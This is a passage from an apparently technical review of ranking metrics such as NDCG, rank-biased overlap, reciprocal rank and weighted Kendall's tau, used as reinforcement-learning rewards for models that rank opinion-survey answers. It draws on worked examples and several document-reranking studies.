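The most common is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen set out in *Cumulated gain-based evaluation of IR techniques* (2002). Each item has a gain, a number that expresses how valuable it is, and items further down the list count for less. The total for a ranking of K items is

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + g_K/log₂(K + 1),

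where gₖ is the gain of the item in place k. NDCG divides this by the DCG of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking earns 1. In a list of four, the places multiply the gains by 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. NDCG@10, the usual version for documents, counts only the first ten places.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010) by William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel. It compares the top d items of both rankings at every depth d and takes a weighted sum of the shares they have in common:

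RBO = (1 − p) × (o₁ + p·o₂ + p²·o₃ + …),

where o_d is the overlap at depth d divided by d. The designer picks p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. On a list of K answers, a perfect ranking earns 1 − p^K, so the figures below divide by that.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item in a ranked list. The question-answering track of the 1999 Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly competition for search systems, scored its entrants this way. For a survey question, the natural equivalent is 1 divided by the position where the model ranks the group's top answer.

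Weighted versions of Kendall's tau give each pair of items its own weight. Grace Shieh proposed one in *A weighted Kendall's tau statistic* (1998). A later version by Sebastiano Vigna, from 2015, can weight a pair in places i and j by 1/i + 1/j. In a list of four, the top pair then has a weight of 1.5 and the bottom pair 0.58. (SciPy's function for this treats larger numbers as better, so a program that passes rank numbers, with 1 for the best answer, would put the most weight on the bottom of the list.)

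The next table applies these measures to the running example, where the target is A,B,C,D and the shares are 41, 39, 15 and 5 percent. RBO uses p = 0.9, and the weights in weighted Kendall depend on positions in the target. The figures are exact calculations, not results from a study.

| Model's ranking | NDCG, shares as gains | NDCG, gains from rank | RBO | Weighted Kendall | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
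| A,B,D,C | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1 |
| A,C,B,D | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1 |
| B,A,C,D | 0.990 | 0.862 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| B,A,D,C | 0.981 | 0.855 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B,C,D,A | 0.912 | 0.743 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.25 |
| D,B,C,A | 0.728 | 0.627 | 0.50 | −0.73 | 0.25 |
| D,C,B,A | 0.686 | 0.602 | 0.37 | −1 | 0.25 |

Every measure in the table scores B,A,C,D, which swaps the top two answers, higher than D,B,C,A, which swaps the first and last. The position-match reward ranks them in the opposite order. The measures in the table never fall when the model corrects the order of two neighboring answers.

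RBO and reciprocal rank are coarser than the other measures. If the group's ranking is A,B,C,D, RBO gives B,C,D,A and D,B,C,A the same score, although the first puts the second most popular answer on top and the other puts the least popular there. Neither starts with A, so both have zero overlap with the group's ranking at depth 1, and their overlaps are equal at every other depth too. Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of A.

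### What NDCG counts as an error

With shares as gains, NDCG barely distinguishes the target from B,A,C,D. Swapping two neighboring answers lowers DCG by the gap between their shares times the gap between their positions' multipliers. For the top two answers, the shares differ by 0.02 and the multipliers by 0.37, so the loss is about 0.007 out of 0.753. After whitening, what matters is the loss relative to the spread of scores over random rankings. This swap lowers NDCG by 0.09 standard deviations, Kendall's measure by 0.68, and the position-match reward by 2.6.

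This leniency is useful when the survey can't reliably separate the two answers. NDCG resembles the margin-weighted Kendall reward, which also multiplies each answer's share by a number set by its rank and adds the results. The Kendall multipliers are evenly spaced (3, 1, −1 and −3), while NDCG's fall quickly at first and then level off. Swapping the top two answers therefore lowers NDCG about five times as much as swapping the bottom two with the same gap in shares.

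NDCG barely penalizes errors low in the list. A,B,D,C puts "no opinion" above an answer with three times as much support and still earns 0.991. In the country with shares of 90, 5, 3 and 2 percent, A,D,C,B reverses everything below first place and earns 0.994. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) offsets this weakness in a search system by adding a second term to NDCG, equal to half the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in the right order. A similar term over all pairs of answers would lower the reward for A,D,C,B to 83% of the maximum.

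The designer also has to choose the gains, and this choice can matter more than the choice of measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models, derives gains from places in the true ranking. The top item in a list of four has a relevance of 4, the next 3, and so on, and the gain is 2 to the power of the relevance, minus 1. That gives gains of 15, 7, 3 and 1, which produce the "gains from rank" column above. Swapping the top two answers then costs 0.138 instead of 0.010, whether the survey separated them by two points or by 85. A program that uses these gains has given up the information about margins. (*Personalized RewardBench* uses NDCG, RBO, weighted Kendall and Spearman's correlation to compare rankings, not as training rewards.)

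NDCG is high even for poor rankings. With shares as gains, a random ranking of the four answers averages 0.85 and a complete reversal earns 0.69. These high scores inflate the fairness index, as in the shares task. If a ranking earned 1 from one country and 0.69 from another, the index would be 0.97, well above the 0.9 at which the adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues switches to a plain average. Rescaling NDCG so that the worst possible ranking earns 0 would avoid this.

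### Averaging NDCG over groups

When a program averages NDCG over groups, the best compromise lists the answers in order of total gain. This is because, as with Spearman's correlation, adding up the groups' scores for a ranking gives the same result as adding up each answer's gains across groups and then computing a single DCG. The discount affects how strongly training favors that ranking over others, but not which ranking is best.

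If the gains are Borda points, the compromise is therefore the Borda count's ranking, which is B,A,C for the nine groups in the earlier example. Gains that double with each rank select the same ranking there but can differ from the Borda count in other cases. NDCG can thus give the top more weight and still lead to the Borda compromise, which the position-match reward doesn't do, despite its name. Spearman's correlation leads to the same compromise without the extra weight at the top.

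If the gains are shares, the best compromise ranks answers by their average share across countries, apart from small differences caused by dividing by each country's best DCG. On Germany's influence, the British and Hungarian targets differ only in whether "DK/Refused" (D) comes before "too little" (B). D and B have shares of 10% and 3% in Britain and 7% and 8% in Hungary. The averages are 8.5% for D and 5.5% for B, so the best compromise is the British order, A,C,D,B. Under exact match and Kendall's measure the two countries' targets tie, because those rewards don't depend on the size of the gap between D and B, which is seven points in Britain and one in Hungary.

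None of the cited studies makes these calculations, and neither ranking study trained a model on NDCG.

### Experiments that keep the output the same

Most training experiments with these measures are in document reranking, where a fast search method finds perhaps 100 documents for a query and a language model puts them in a better order. The model usually sees about 20 documents at a time, and often only one of them is labeled relevant.

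In *ERANK*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the cleanest comparison of rewards. Their model reads one document at a time and scores its relevance from 0 to 10, and the documents are then ranked by score. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model with supervised training and ran GRPO on 2,048 queries with 20 documents each, varying the reward while keeping the form of the output the same.

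One reward was calculated separately for each document and fell with the squared difference between the model's score and a larger model's score. The other two depended on the ranking. For each document, the program sampled five scores, then sorted all 100 scores for the query together. Each score for the relevant document earned its reciprocal rank or its contribution to NDCG, depending on the reward. An irrelevant document's score received a penalty if it ranked above any of the relevant document's scores. The table shows results on four collections of tests, where higher is better.

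| Reward | BRIGHT | FollowIR | BEIR (five sets) | TREC DL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 22.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 68.1 | 32.8 |
| Squared error | 22.3 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 | 31.1 |
| NDCG | 21.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 33.8 |
| Reciprocal rank | 22.7 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 68.9 | 33.8 |

Rewards that took account of the whole list beat the reward that didn't. Training with that reward left the model worse on average than it was before reinforcement learning. NDCG and reciprocal rank tied on average, and each was ahead on two of the four collections. Cai and colleagues prefer reciprocal rank for its consistency.

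The tie is less surprising because the two rewards were so similar. Each query had one relevant document, so both rewards depended on that document's rank and differed only in how fast the credit fell. First place earned 1 under both, while second place earned 0.5 under reciprocal rank and 0.63 under NDCG's discount. For irrelevant documents that the model correctly ranked below the relevant one, both used the same squared-error formula. The experiment supports rewarding the order of the list, but it can't show how best to order several answers that all matter.

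Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the order of 20 passages. They had relevance grades from 0 to 3 for just 179 queries, and drew many different sets of passages for each query to make about 12,000 training examples. Their reward measures improvement over the order in which the passages arrived:

r = (NDCG of new order − NDCG of original order) / (best possible NDCG − NDCG of original order).

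Zhang and colleagues also tried plain NDCG and the improvement without the division as rewards. On BRIGHT, which tests searches that need reasoning, training with plain NDCG led to a score of 16.7, the undivided improvement to 17.2 and the full formula to 17.7. The three rewards ranked in the same order on the other two collections. They conclude that the full formula gives a better training signal.

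There is a reason to doubt this. The original order's NDCG is the same for every output sampled from a prompt, so GRPO's usual rescaling cancels the subtraction. Plain NDCG and the undivided improvement should then train the model identically, at least when every output is well formed. The two runs nevertheless differed by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the three collections. Unless malformed outputs or a different kind of rescaling explains it, that gap is a rough measure of the luck involved in a single run, and the full formula's further lead of 0.5 to 0.6 points is no larger. (The division can have a real effect, because it changes how much the ranking counts relative to a format score that makes up 20% of the reward.)

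### Adding rank-biased overlap

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, add two terms to NDCG:

r = NDCG@10 + 0.2 × Recall@10 + 0.1 × RBO.

Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages that reach the top ten. It matters because the model ranks 100 passages through a sliding window of 20, starting at the bottom of the list and carrying the best ten up to the next window. If a window contains two relevant passages, placing them 1st and 11th gives an NDCG of 0.61, while placing them 9th and 10th gives only 0.36, even though only the second order carries both passages forward.

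RBO compares the model's list with a complete target order written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, whereas the NDCG and recall terms use labels that only mark passages as relevant or not. RBO is therefore the part of the reward most like the survey task, where the target is also a complete order estimated by another model.

With all three terms, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.74 on BRIGHT, compared with 34.20 with NDCG alone and 33.15 with supervised training alone. Recall and RBO together therefore added more to the gain from reinforcement learning than NDCG did. But Liu and colleagues removed both at once, so we can't tell whether RBO helped. NDCG alone also did better than all three terms on at least three of BRIGHT's twelve datasets, including biology, where it scored 59.6 compared with 56.7.

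The choice of reward also mattered much less than whether the model had supervised training first. Without that training, it scored only 28.69, even with the full reward.

### When the output changes too

In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025) train a model to pick the most relevant of 20 documents instead of ranking them all. The reward is 1 if the choice is right and the answer is in the required format, and 0 otherwise. To rank a full list, a sorting program repeatedly calls the model to pick the best document from a set. The researchers chose this task partly because their training data has on average about one judged relevant document per query, so it contains no true ranking to compare with.

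On a web search test, this right-or-wrong reward raised the NDCG@10 of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.605 to 0.713 and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.712 to 0.727. Supervised training did slightly better (0.734 and 0.738), but it used the full dataset, while reinforcement learning used only 18% of it. The reward isn't very sparse, because eight random guesses among 20 documents would include the right one 34% of the time. With four survey answers the figure would be 90%, so a reward for naming only the top answer would be easy to learn from, but it would teach the model nothing directly about the order of the other three.

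In Zhang and colleagues' tests, REARANK's model scored higher on average than Rank-R1's, for example 17.7 to 16.4 on BRIGHT, but the two models had different training data. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIT v3*, removed that difference by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with each recipe on the same 11,700 examples from a recruitment company. The task was to rank résumés for a job, with one accepted candidate in each set.

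Before training, the model's NDCG@10 was 47.5. The Rank-R1 recipe raised it to 52.4 and the REARANK recipe to 55.0. Yu and colleagues say the REARANK recipe did better because the model practices writing a complete order, as it does in use, and because naming one résumé gives a weaker signal.

The experiment can't separate those two explanations because the recipes differ in both output and reward. The rewards were less different than "full list" suggests. With one accepted candidate per set, NDCG depends only on that candidate's place, so the REARANK recipe amounted to partial credit for a near miss on a single item. One could isolate the effect of that partial credit by having the model write the full order but rewarding it only when it puts the accepted candidate first.

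The lead also nearly disappears in the same paper's main results table, where the two recipes score 52.1 and 52.4, about the same as the 52.3 of the search system whose order they were meant to improve. The paper's main text doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the number of passes over the list might. The first comparison used two passes, and going from two to one lowered the score of another model in the paper by about 2.5 points, roughly what the REARANK recipe lost between the tables.

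Cleaning the data helped at least as much as changing the recipe. Dropping the examples on which the model's average reward was below 0.4 raised the REARANK recipe's score from 55.0 to 58.0. Yu and colleagues found that in many of the dropped examples, other résumés seemed stronger than the accepted one, often probably because those people had never applied. Training on these wrong targets did harm. Survey targets have errors too, but the same filter would be risky there because it would also remove questions on which a country's opinion is real but surprising, and those may be the ones the model most needs to learn.

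### From documents to opinions

These experiments give moderate support to the idea that a reward should reflect where items land in the list as well as how each one scores by itself. They provide much less evidence about which top-weighted measure suits an opinion question.

Results from document ranking are hard to apply to survey questions mainly because the labels differ. When one document in 20 is relevant, most pairs of documents have no correct order, and a good reward only has to move one item to the top. A survey question has a handful of answers, and every pair has an order unless the shares are equal. Most document experiments therefore barely measure the damage from an error in the middle of such a list. Discounting by position also makes less difference in shorter lists, since NDCG's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.23 between places 1 and 20 but only to 0.43 by place 4.

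Relevance is also more objective than opinion. Two people may disagree about whether a page answers a query, but researchers normally treat one set of labels as correct for everyone. No experiment described here averages NDCG or RBO over groups with conflicting targets, so the calculation above is the only evidence about which compromises score highest under these metrics.

*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) comes closer to human preferences. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to recommend items, maximizing NDCG with gains taken from each user's own feedback. The feedback can be graded or yes/no, and the method can use other ranking measures instead. What people like is a matter of taste, as in an opinion survey, but the model receives information about the user it is ranking for, so it can give different people different rankings. The survey models have to write one ranking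 for every country.
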